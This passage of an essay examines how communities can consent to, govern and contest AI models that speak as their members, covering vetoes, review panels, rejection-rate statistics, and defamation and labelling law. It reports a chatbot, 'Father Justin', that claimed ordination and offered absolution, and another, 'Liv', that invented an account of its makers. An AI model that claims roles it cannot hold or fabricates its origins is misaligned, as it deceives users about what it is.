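Their conclusion also falls short of a veto, since intimacy gives outsiders a reason to hold back that other reasons can outweigh. A tourist who takes Communion after the priest has asked non-Catholics not to is in the wrong, but a comedian may be justified in making fun of the same rite. The reason is stronger when the group is oppressed, because oppressed groups have had less say over their own affairs.

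Other philosophers doubt that intimacy can support such a claim. Carnegy-Arbuthnott (2025), in *Cultural Appropriation and Group Ownership Claims*, notes that millions of couples call each other "babe", and no couple's use of it spoils anyone else's. A couple cares instead that neither partner uses the name for a third person. By the same reasoning, a community's members can keep sharing their jokes even if a chatbot imitates them. Dodd (2021), in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*, accepts that intimacy can give outsiders reasons to refrain but holds that a group can be mistaken about whether anyone has breached it. Erich Hatala Matthes, in *Cultural Appropriation and Oppression*, would ask instead whether the borrowing worsens or expresses oppression.

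Carnegy-Arbuthnott's own proposal fits models better than intimacy does. She starts from people's interest in presenting themselves to others on their own terms, and argues that an oppressed group can have something like ownership of a style when others have long denied its members that chance. When a model speaks as the group, it presents the group to others, so it directly affects this interest. Her argument gives a stronger claim to a people whom outsiders have caricatured for two centuries than to a comfortable majority church. She also thinks that such claims will succeed only in particular circumstances, because members often disagree.

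A group may also fear a system that recognises it too well. Since 2017 Germany's asylum office has used software that analyses recordings of Arabic-speaking applicants to estimate where they come from. Someone from a small dialect community might reasonably prefer that no machine could identify that dialect. In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people about software that guesses gender. Their responses were nearly all negative. They worried about their privacy and about what would happen when the software got them wrong, and they doubted that it could recognise something so subjective. The Martinican writer Édouard Glissant defended a "right to opacity", meaning that people should not have to make themselves fully understandable to others to be accepted.

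Opacity is a good reason for a community to withhold its recordings and decline to help, but it can't justify stopping everyone else from describing the community. That would require neighbours, journalists and former members to stay silent.

### Who would hold the veto

In 2015 Boston's Museum of Fine Arts invited visitors to try on kimonos in front of Monet's painting of his wife wearing one. The Japanese broadcaster NHK had supplied the kimonos. A small group of protesters of various ethnic backgrounds denounced the event, Japanese counter-protesters came to defend it, and the museum stopped letting people wear the kimonos. Nguyen and Strohl take no side on the museum's decision, but they criticize outsiders who defer automatically to whoever objects, because this lets the most restrictive members of a group, and sometimes people who aren't members, overrule all the others.

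Nguyen and Strohl admit that they have no neat solution for groups without a procedure for deciding things. Such a group will never unanimously permit or refuse something, so if outsiders wait for unanimity, whichever answer they treat as the default always stands. Nguyen and Strohl suggest treating a wish as the group's when a considerable number of members express it and hardly any dissent. Native American commentators' wish that shops stop selling imitation war bonnets seems to meet this test, but few groups would come that close to agreement about a chatbot.

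In groups that do have a procedure, the people in charge may use a veto against their own members. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that rights granted to a minority culture often strengthen the men who run it, and that women, particularly younger women, need to take a full part in negotiating those rights. A council of older men might reject a model because it accurately reproduces what young women in the community say about arranged marriage.

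Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) distinguishes "external protections", which shield a group from decisions made by the larger society, from "internal restrictions", which limit what the group's own members may do. Kymlicka thinks liberals can accept many external protections but should generally oppose internal restrictions. A council that forbids a software company to sell a model of the community is protecting the community from outsiders, but if it forbids the young women to publish a model trained on their own essays, it is restricting its members. A rule on vetoes can allow the first ban and not the second by specifying that vetoes bind only outsiders.

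Ayelet Shachar's *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) discusses Julia Martinez, whose pueblo in New Mexico would not admit her children as members because their father was an outsider, although it admitted the children of men who had married outsiders. In 1978 the US Supreme Court left the rule in place. The pueblo governs itself, so outsiders have good reason to leave its membership rules to it. But a model of the pueblo's views that presented only the official rule would leave out the views of Martinez and everyone who agreed with her. Shachar recommends splitting authority over contested matters so that no single body holds all of it. For a model, the council could control ceremonial texts, and the women of the pueblo could choose women to judge what the model generates about the pueblo's women.

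A review process can be captured even when everyone involved means well. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò observes in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) that when institutions defer to a marginalised group, they defer to the members already in the room, who are rarely the worst off. A company looking for six reviewers will tend to find people who speak its language, have free afternoons and know someone who works there. Drawing names by lot and paying for people's time would help, but a company can draw names only from groups that keep a list of members.

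A list of members leaves out people who have left the group. Someone who grew up in a strict religious community and left at 25 may know its teaching better than most who stayed. She might train a model on the letters its leaders sent her, so that parents whose children have joined can practise talking to them. The leaders would refuse consent, and if she appealed to the members, the leaders could reply that she is no longer one of them. Nguyen and Strohl identify a circular problem: a group should set its own boundaries, but we need to know the boundaries to know who may vote on them. If leaders can expel critics before holding a vote, the result shows very little about whether the community consents.

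A veto over research would do the most damage where research is most needed, because the groups with the most to hide would use it first. Hateful groups are the clearest example. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, fine-tuned a model on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board. Hugging Face, the company hosting the model, soon blocked access to it because of the harm it could do. The people who needed protection were the targets of the posts, and nobody suggested that the board's users should have been asked.

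Matthes offers the Ku Klux Klan as a counterexample to Nguyen and Strohl, because its rituals also bind its members together. Nguyen and Strohl reply that the Klan's intimacy counts for something in principle, but that its contemptible character drastically outweighs it. On either view, the Klan should not get a veto. Nor should it validate models of itself, since it would probably approve one that described it as a heritage society and reject one trained on its actual speeches. Less extreme groups can also prefer flattering models, so someone independent should check members' judgements on any question that a survey or an archive can settle.

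### What fills an empty place

Vetoes can leave an ensemble incomplete even when every group uses its veto sincerely. If ten groups can each refuse to take part, and each refuses independently with probability 0.1, all ten take part with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At least one group is therefore missing about 65% of the time. For all ten to take part 90% of the time, each group's chance of refusing would have to be about 1%.

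In practice, refusals may cluster. If all ten groups decided together, as in a boycott, there would be a 10% chance that all of them refused and a 90% chance that none did. But an operator who wants to include many groups and gives each a veto should generally plan for some to be missing.

The easiest plan is to leave the refusing group out and share its weight among the others, but this has the same effect as assuming that its members think like everyone else. If the group makes up 10% of a population, and 80% of its members oppose a law that 40% of everyone else opposes, total opposition is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%. Without the group, the ensemble's estimate is 40%.

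When a user asks for the missing group's own view, the larger model can still answer from whatever its makers trained it on. *JaleesBench* gives a rough idea of how good such a substitute is. Its scale runs from −1, for advice that would harm a Muslim's character, to +1, for advice in the manner of the Prophet, and it scores each system after the user has pushed back once. The scores below are for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model on which Ansari runs, and for Ansari itself:

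| What the system has | Score |
|---|---|
| General model, knowing nothing about the user | −0.26 |
| General model, told that the user is a practising Muslim | +0.28 |
| General model, told this and given a one-page guide | +0.70 |
| Ansari, knowing nothing about the user | +0.48 |
| Ansari, told that the user is a practising Muslim and given the same guide | +0.66 |

The general model was a poor substitute for Ansari without instructions, but it did about as well, given the margin of error, when both had the same page of instructions. Other language models assigned these scores, and they rated advice, so the scores don't show how well either system would portray Muslims. If something similar holds for portrayals, a community that refuses to supply an adapter could still prevent the worst substitutes by publishing a page of guidance. An operator could also write such a page itself and stop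 asking communities for anything.

The general model also has its own leanings. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports that all 20 models tested on conversions among 14 religious categories favoured some conversions over others. A model might, for example, respond more warmly to a Hindu thinking of becoming Catholic than to a Catholic thinking of becoming Hindu. If a faith stays out of an ensemble, a general model with preferences like these will answer such questions instead.

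This gives refusal serious drawbacks for the group, but doesn't make it pointless. A group that stays out denies the operator the right to say that the group took part. The operator can respect that by marking the place as empty, with a line such as "This community declined to take part", and by labelling anything the larger model generates about the group as the operator's own description. If the operator quietly fills the place with a persona instead, it hides the refusal from users, and the refusal may be what the group most wanted them to know about.

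### Different powers for different uses

A single rule for every model would be too strict for a survey researcher or too lax for a museum with recordings of a secret ceremony. It makes more sense to vary the group's powers according to how the model will be used, and to decide in advance what happens if the group never answers. Otherwise, many cases will be settled by accident because of the problem with defaults that Nguyen and Strohl describe.

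| Use | Who chooses the texts | Who judges the output | Can the group forbid it? | If the group does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The researcher, on the terms under which people shared them | The researcher, preferably with members' help | No | The research goes ahead |
| Public product in the group's name | The group | A panel of members, which publishes its disagreements | It can refuse its name and voice | The company uses another, accurate label |
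| Sacred or restricted knowledge | The people whom the group's rules entrust with it | The same people | Yes | Nobody builds the model |
| Official consultation | The group, if it wants a model at all | The group | Yes, as a replacement for being consulted | Officials consult people directly |

The defaults differ because the mistakes have different consequences. A researcher who wrongly goes ahead can correct or withdraw a paper that few people outside her field have read, whereas if she had to wait for an answer, any group that preferred not to be studied could prevent the research by not replying. If a developer wrongly trains a model on a secret ceremony and releases it, nobody can make the ceremony secret again. A missing museum exhibit is a small loss by comparison, and the museum can still open it later if the custodians agree.

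Public products fall in between. A company that wants the credibility of a group's name should accept the group's choice of texts and its verdict on the output, because customers will assume that the group stands behind both. A company that calls its product only "a model trained on public writing by Methodists" needs less from Methodists, although it still has to be accurate and obtain its texts fairly. Parody needs no approval, as long as the audience can tell it is parody.

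Officials who want to use a model instead of consulting people face the strictest rule except for the one on sacred knowledge, for the reasons given in the discussion of the ministry and the Somali families. Curating and validating would not be enough here.

Leaders will be tempted to protect embarrassing material by calling it sacred. One check is to ask whether the restriction existed before anyone proposed a model, and whether members observe it themselves. A people that has always told certain stories only in winter would pass, but a church that first declares its financial records sacred after a journalist asks for them would not. The check will sometimes be unfair to a community that never needed a written rule until machines could copy its songs, so custodians should be able to show that a restriction exists by describing how people have behaved, without producing a document.

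## How a group can contest a model that misrepresents it

Many groups find out about a model of themselves only after it is in use, when it is too late to choose its texts or refuse consent. They can still complain, but getting a date wrong calls for different evidence and remedies than using a prayer without permission.

Suppose a travel company sells tourists a chatbot that speaks as a native of a small island. It gives the wrong month for the lifeboat festival, which is a factual error. It soon brings up drink and superstition whatever users ask, which is a stereotype. It never mentions the Polish families who have worked in the fish plant for twenty years, which omits part of the group. It lists the names of the drowned, which their families say aloud only at a yearly service, and this discloses restricted knowledge. It also greets users with "Brought to you by the islanders", which falsely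 implies approval, because no islander approved it.

| Complaint | Evidence that would establish it | Remedy that fits | Who can bring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The answer, and a reliable source that contradicts it | Correction, with suspension if the error is dangerous | Anyone |
| Stereotype | A pattern across many answers, compared with members' own accounts | Correction of the model, or removal if the stereotype is what the product sells | Any member |
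| Omission | How often answers mention the missing members, compared with their share of the group | New material from them, or a narrower label | The missing members |
| Restricted knowledge | One answer, which the knowledge's custodians confirm in confidence | Immediate suspension, then removal and compensation | The custodians |
| False approval | The label or advertisement, and proof that nobody with authority agreed | Relabelling, and a share of what the label earned | The body whose approval the label implies, or any member if there is none |

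A single answer can prove that a model made an error or disclosed something it shouldn't have, but a group needs many answers to prove a stereotype. For example, some people on an island do drink, and there is nothing wrong with a chatbot mentioning it once. If the islanders object that it rarely mentions anything else about them, they have to count how often drinking and other subjects come up across many answers.

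It is hard to prove publicly that a chatbot has revealed restricted knowledge. If the families announce that the chatbot has the right names, they complete the disclosure themselves. They could instead confirm the names privately to someone both sides trust. The company should suspend the chatbot before that person reports, because it may otherwise repeat the names to hundreds of tourists.

Sometimes nobody outside the group can tell whether software has copied restricted knowledge or made something up. Okely explains in *The problem with AI generated images* that traditional Aboriginal body markings are unique to each language group, hold sacred knowledge and follow strict rules. Some AI-made pictures of "Indigenous Australians" on Adobe's stock image site had meaningless markings. Those are errors, but a real marking in the wrong place may disclose restricted knowledge, and Adobe would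 have to ask the people concerned to find out which kind it was selling. National Indigenous Times reports in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* that it put such concerns to Adobe, which left many of them unanswered and referred to its Reconciliation Action Plan.

A chatbot's account of how it was made is poor evidence. Meta ran a chatbot called Liv with the persona of a Black queer woman, and the columnist Karen Attiah asked it why its creators had not drawn on Black queer people. The reply, according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), was that its creators had "admitted they lacked diverse references". Language models readily generate plausible answers to leading questions, and Liv probably had no record of who made it. Training records or a statement from Meta's staff would be much better evidence. Meta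 removed the profiles, but it said it did so because a bug stopped people from blocking them, so the removal doesn't show that the company accepted the complaint.

Compensation is the hardest remedy to direct to the right people. Refunds would go to the tourists, not to the islanders the chatbot portrayed. If the company had earned £30,000 with the false greeting, it could pay some of that to the islanders, but they might have no organisation to receive it. In that case, the company could fund something specific, such as recordings of the older residents, much as the Havasupai settlement included a programme of joint work as well as money.

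### Four complaints and what came of them

The Plains Cree case began with a series of books on Amazon. One of them, *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, was by a "Thomas Bear", described on Amazon as a distinguished expert on the language. Others covered Ojibwe and Blackfoot, and they sold for 45 to 65 Canadian dollars. A woman who bought the Ojibwe verb book complained on Facebook that it was full of wrong translations.

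APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* reports that the broadcaster showed a sample to Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor from the Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation, who saw within seconds that something was wrong. The book translated *nikan*, "in the front", as "all", and he didn't recognise some of the other words. He also pointed out that Cree does not fully have adjectives. Lewis had never heard of Bear, although Plains Cree instructors mostly know one another, and a search for the book's ISBN found nothing. Three AI detectors rated the introduction as entirely machine-made. Such detectors are unreliable, but the complaint didn't depend on them, since the translations were wrong whoever had written them.

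Amazon removed the book and several other titles after APTN contacted it, but a few similar books stayed on sale. The Ojibwe series became "currently unavailable" after an outcry, then came back under new listings. In ALTLab's *AI* (2024), a University of Alberta researcher who had asked ChatGPT for ten common Cree verbs feared that someone could just as easily ask for a thousand, in any language. A seller loses little when Amazon removes a book that cost almost nothing to produce.

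"Father Justin" changed much faster. Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched the chatbot on 23 April 2024 as a grey-bearded priest who called users "my child". Deseret News (2024) reports that it "absolved" a woman who had used the words of confession, and told someone else that a living bishop had ordained it. Catholics protested on social media. OSV News' *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha* reports that the character had stopped responding by about five o'clock the next afternoon, and returned a few hours later as plain "Justin" in a button-down shirt.

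The critics could appeal to Catholic doctrine rather than taste. Only an ordained priest can absolve sins, and the chatbot had claimed that role, which software cannot hold. Catholic Answers had spent four or five months developing the app and had tested it with questions from callers to its radio show, judging the answers accurate. But people don't call a radio show to confess their sins, so the test would probably have missed this problem.

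Relabelling the priest character as a layperson was a sensible remedy, though perhaps an incomplete one, because a lay character that still offered absolution would be no better. America magazine (2024) quotes a statement in which the organisation's president, Christopher Check, promised a new lay character within a week or so. Deseret News notes that he did not mention the earlier character's offer of absolution.

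In 2026, a complaint about a stereotype got an AI-made Instagram account removed. The account, "Rabbi Goldman", featured an Orthodox rabbi who presented tax evasion and secret financial knowledge as Jewish habits, and it had more than 1.4 million followers. i24NEWS's *AI-generated antisemitic Rabbi racks up millions of followers with questionable financial advice* reports that the account led to a nine-dollar manual whose full title promised to teach people to invest "Like the Jews". According to Jewish Insider, the campaign group Combat Antisemitism Movement published a report on such accounts on a Wednesday in late March, and the rabbi's Instagram page was gone by that Sunday night.

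Meta removed the Instagram account quickly, but the character stayed online through other accounts. Jewish Insider's *Meta removes antisemitic AI account ‘Rabbi Goldman’ after backlash* (2026) found new accounts that described themselves as backups, one of which already had 18,500 followers. The rabbi's Facebook page, with about 180,000 followers, also remained active, although Meta owns both services. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Fake AI ‘Rabbis’ Push Antisemitic Conspiracies to Millions Online* reports that Meta has since removed more than 60 Instagram accounts in five languages, but that such characters soon reappear. In May, the group's *AI-Generated “Rabbi” Accounts on TikTok Disseminating Antisemitic Tropes* (2026) listed 49 more accounts on TikTok.

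Critics of "Jarren", an AI-generated man who looks Aboriginal and sometimes wears body paint, had less success. Since December 2025 he has presented wildlife videos to about 200,000 followers under the name Bush Legend. His creator, Keagan Mason, lives in New Zealand and is not Aboriginal. Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, objected in NITV's *No Mob, No Country* (January 2026) that Jarren takes space from real First Nations rangers and that people were repackaging Aboriginal culture for attention and profit.

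Mason replied through his character Jarren, who said in a video, "I'm not here to represent any culture or group," and advised viewers who disliked it to scroll on. Mason told reporters that he had always labelled his work clearly. But Guenzler (2026), in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*, reports that the pages described themselves only as "digitally created", that the videos had no AI label on Facebook or Instagram, and that a filter deleted comments calling them AI. If so, Mason was removing information that followers needed to judge his denial.

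In mid-February, about a month after the NITV article, Mason was still defending the series in Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026). The OECD's register of AI incidents also lists the dispute, as *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation* (2026). The entry may help researchers, but it doesn't oblige Mason to do anything.

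These four disputes all reached the press, so complaints in general probably succeed less often than these did. Still, the four cases suggest that success depends heavily on whether the person in charge needs the complainants. Catholic Answers could hardly do its work without the goodwill of Catholics. Amazon and Meta had rules and reputations to protect, and could satisfy their critics by deleting a page. Mason's audience mostly seemed to believe in Jarren, and he could keep that audience without winning over his Aboriginal critics.

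### Who may complain when members disagree

Not all Catholics objected to Father Justin. Check dismissed part of the reaction as "pearl-clutching", and Father Thomas Dailey, who teaches at a seminary in Pennsylvania, praised the organisation for acting on the feedback. Such disagreement matters to only some complaints.

A group's approval of a model doesn't excuse its factual errors. If a chatbot gives June as the date of an island's lifeboat festival and the festival is in August, the date is wrong even if the island's hoteliers like the chatbot. One resident can prove the error with a poster from last year's festival.

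When a model leaves out some members of a group, the majority can overrule them, just as it can on a review panel. The Polish families should be able to complain without anyone else's support, and the company should not consider their complaint resolved because the island council is satisfied.

A group that is divided over a model has not approved it as a group, which makes a label that falsely claims its approval easier to contest. If the hoteliers' association endorses the chatbot and the fishermen denounce it, "Brought to you by the islanders" is untrue. "Made with the hoteliers' association" would be accurate, so the fishermen would have no complaint about the label, though they might still object to the chatbot's portrayal of islanders as drunk and superstitious.

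Bao and colleagues define the parties to such disagreements broadly, as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or duties a system's decision materially affects. This would include the hoteliers, the fishermen and the Polish families. The definition helps decide whom to hear but not who should win, and Bao and colleagues point out that there is often no mechanism for deciding contested cases. The company and the islanders could appoint an arbiter before the chatbot goes on sale, when neither side knows what the first dispute will be about.

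Jarren's critics faced a different difficulty because he belongs to no particular nation. If Mason had called him a Larrakia man, Larrakia institutions could have said that they did not know him. Critics from several peoples objected, as did Peter Lucas-Jones, the Māori head of Te Hiku Media, but nobody could speak for the whole group Jarren portrays. A maker can avoid every institution with the authority to object by being vague about whom a model represents. Any member of the wider group should therefore be able to complain, since otherwise the vaguest portrayals would be the safest to publish.

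Complaints can also come from outside the group. In 2026 Meta and TikTok removed "Gideon Smith", an AI-made singer presented as a right-leaning man from the American Midwest. JNS's *Meta, TikTok remove AI-generated account that released anti-Israel song* reports that they removed the account after Combat Antisemitism Movement complained that it used a fake persona to spread antisemitism and anti-Israel propaganda, and did not disclose that it was AI. Outsiders may well have good grounds to complain about deception, but the removal doesn't settle whether the singer misrepresented Midwestern conservatives, and the article doesn't mention any who complained. The campaign group also says it has a strong working relationship with Meta. An island of 3,000 people would not have one.

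### When a panel rejects 24 answers out of 200

The islanders' complaint about drink and superstition needs a count, so suppose a panel of them reads 200 of the chatbot's answers and rejects 24. That is 12%, but another 200 answers would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The usual estimate of this uncertainty starts from the standard error:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.023

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 12% gives a 95% interval from 7.5% to 16.5%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small percentages, gives 8.2% to 17.2%. If the islanders repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the share of all the chatbot's answers that the panel would reject.

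Whether 12% is too many depends on the threshold. The company wants 20%, which the chatbot clearly passes, and the islanders want 5%, which it clearly fails. If they set the threshold after seeing the result, they are in effect deciding whether the chatbot passes.

Even a threshold agreed in advance may not settle the matter. If the two sides had agreed on 10%, 29 or more rejections in 200 answers would be good evidence that the true rate is above the threshold, and 11 or fewer would be good evidence that it is below. Any number from 12 to 28, including the panel's 24, would leave the matter in doubt. The panel would have to read about 870 answers before a 12% rejection rate clearly exceeded 10%. So the two sides also need to agree who loses if the result is unclear. The company should lose if it sells the chatbot in the islanders' name, because it is asking to use their credibility.

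The choice of sample matters as much. Check complained that some users had deliberately tried to trick Father Justin, and that one who succeeded had a substantial background in AI. Such users find real faults, but how often they get a bad answer reveals little about how often ordinary users do. If the company picks the questions, they are likely to be too easy. The fairest sample is a random draw from questions tourists have actually asked, with any trick questions scored separately. The Combat Antisemitism Movement's study of TikTok examined 24 videos from four accounts without explaining how it chose them. That sample shows that the videos exist and what they claim. It can't show how common they are, but nobody needs a rate to object to accounts that exist to sell "Jewish financial wisdom".

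The rejection rate can depend more on the rule for combining the readers' opinions than on the chatbot. Suppose three islanders read each of 200 answers. If an answer counts as rejected only when all three reject it, 9 answers are rejected, or 4.5%. If two rejections are enough, the count rises to 24, or 12%, and if one is enough, it rises to 52, or 26%. The islanders should choose the readers and the rule before anyone sees an answer. Otherwise, each side will ask for a new panel whenever it dislikes the old one.

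The chatbot's 12% rejection rate also means little until the panel has judged some human answers, because islanders who disagree among themselves may reject each other's answers too. The islanders could ask a varied group of their neighbours to answer the same 200 questions, then mix the two sets so that the panel doesn't know which is which. If the panel rejected 20 of the neighbours' answers, the chatbot would be only two percentage points worse, with a 95% interval from about 4 points better to 8 points worse. That would not show that the chatbot portrays the islanders worse than they portray themselves. If the panel rejected only four, the gap would be ten points, with an interval of about 5 to 15, and the complaint would be strong.

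However, a count gives every rejected answer the same weight, even if twenty-three are mildly insulting and the twenty-fourth contains the names of the drowned. The agreement should therefore list the faults that justify suspending the chatbot after a single case, whatever the percentage.

### Why defamation law rarely protects a group

A panel's verdict doesn't bind a company that never agreed to accept it, so the islanders might turn to the courts. Defamation law covers damaging falsehoods, but it protects individual reputations, and a claimant has to show that the statement was about them.

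Coffin (1977), in *Lionel G. Arcand v. The Evening Call Publishing Company*, explained how American courts apply defamation law to groups. A newspaper columnist had asked whether an unnamed policeman from Bellingham, Massachusetts, had locked himself and a woman in the back of a police car. All 21 of the town's police officers sued, for $525,000 each. The appeals court upheld the dismissal because a story about one unidentified officer did not reflect on the other 20.

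The size of the group also matters. Coffin cites a case in which someone had described a store's saleswomen in general as prostitutes. The court held that a group of 382 saleswomen was too large for the remark to defame any one of them, but it allowed claims over statements about the store's nine models and 25 salesmen. By this reasoning, if a chatbot generated "every sister in this convent steals from the collection" about nine nuns, each nun might have a claim. The "Rabbi Goldman" videos contained accusations about millions of Jews, so they probably gave no individual Jew a claim, although they could do far more harm.

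This rule is justified because lawsuits by large groups would threaten critics, much as a general veto over models would. Coffin thought the policemen's theory would discourage people from reporting that a judge had fallen asleep or a band member was drunk, since every colleague could sue. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press also defends the rule in *Florio v. Gallaudet University*, a case that fraternity alumni brought over news reports.

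American law once seemed ready to protect groups directly. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction under a state group libel law for circulating a petition against Black people moving into white neighbourhoods. But the Court has since shown little enthusiasm for the decision, and Victoria Saker Woeste, writing in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, calls group libel a fringe category. Another reference article, *Group Libel*, argues that the Court's later defamation decisions have undermined the reasoning behind *Beauharnais*. Many other countries punish incitement to hatred against racial or religious groups. Those laws might apply to the fake rabbis, but a chatbot that made islanders look backward and drunk would hardly count as incitement.

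### What labelling laws suggest

Woeste also describes a more successful approach. In 1907 a hotel in Atlantic City turned away a prominent Jewish woman, and she complained to the lawyer Louis Marshall. He drafted a New York law, enacted in 1913, that left hoteliers free to choose their guests but banned printed advertisements of discrimination. By 1930 seven states had versions of this narrow rule, though a general right not to be insulted had proved unachievable.

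The US Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990 is similarly narrow. It makes it illegal to sell an art or craft product, or display it for sale, in a way that falsely suggests Indian people made it or that it comes from a particular tribe, according to a brochure on the website of WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency. An individual's first offence can bring a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and the courts can fine a business up to $1 million. Tribes and individual Indian artists can also bring civil suits. They have to prove only that the seller gave a false impression of where the object came from, not that it is ugly, insulting or inaccurate.

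The Act also lets someone who is not a member of a tribe sell work as Indian if the tribe's governing body has certified them as an artisan. A similar rule for models would let an outside developer use a group's name once the group had adopted the model.

The travel company's greeting would break such a rule even if every answer were perfect, because "Brought to you by the islanders" is false. Jarren might break it too. Mason denies speaking for any group, but a presenter with an Aboriginal appearance, body paint and didgeridoo music can suggest something his creator never states, and "falsely suggests" is broad enough to cover that. A company that sold the same island chatbot as "a fictional islander, written in Manchester" would not break the rule, however stereotyped the answers.

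Enforcement is uneven. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Artist who falsely claimed Native American heritage sentenced*, a Seattle artist with no tribal enrolment or heritage received 18 months' probation for selling his work as Native American. Yet *Fake Indian art still a major problem despite federal responsibilities* (2023) describes a market where counterfeits and vague claims of being "Indigenous" persist. The Act also depends on government-recognised tribes that keep membership rolls. Without a roll or an official body, islanders and dialect speakers would find it harder to prove a label false.

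The Act covers arts and crafts, so it probably doesn't apply to a chatbot, but consumer law sometimes applies. The European Union bans businesses from falsely claiming that a public or private body has endorsed a product. A diocese could point to that rule if a company advertised a chatbot as having the bishop's approval when it did not. The rule would be much less useful to a group that has no body that could give such approval.

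Under the European Union's AI Act, any person or organisation, such as a church, a union or an islanders' association, can complain to the national enforcement authority if they have reason to think that someone has breached the Act. But the complaint has to concern a duty that the Act imposes. Since August 2026, companies have had to ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and people who publish deepfakes have had to disclose that the content is artificial.

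Those duties would not have helped the Catholics who objected to Father Justin, since nobody had hidden that it was an AI app. They fit Jarren better, but under the Act a deepfake must resemble existing people, places or events, and lawyers could argue about whether an invented man qualifies. If he does, Mason could comply by adding the words "made with AI". That would not answer Lucas-Jones's objection that this is not Mason's story to tell, because the Act does not require anyone to get a group's approval before making software speak as one of its members.

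When a model stereotypes a large group or leaves out some of a group's members, none of these laws gives the group a binding way to have the portrayal corrected. A contract can, if the company needs something from the group. If the travel company had wanted recordings of the islanders' speech, the islanders could have written the panel, the 10% threshold and the arbiter into the licence. The company has no reason to agree to these terms if it can produce an islander's voice by prompting a model.
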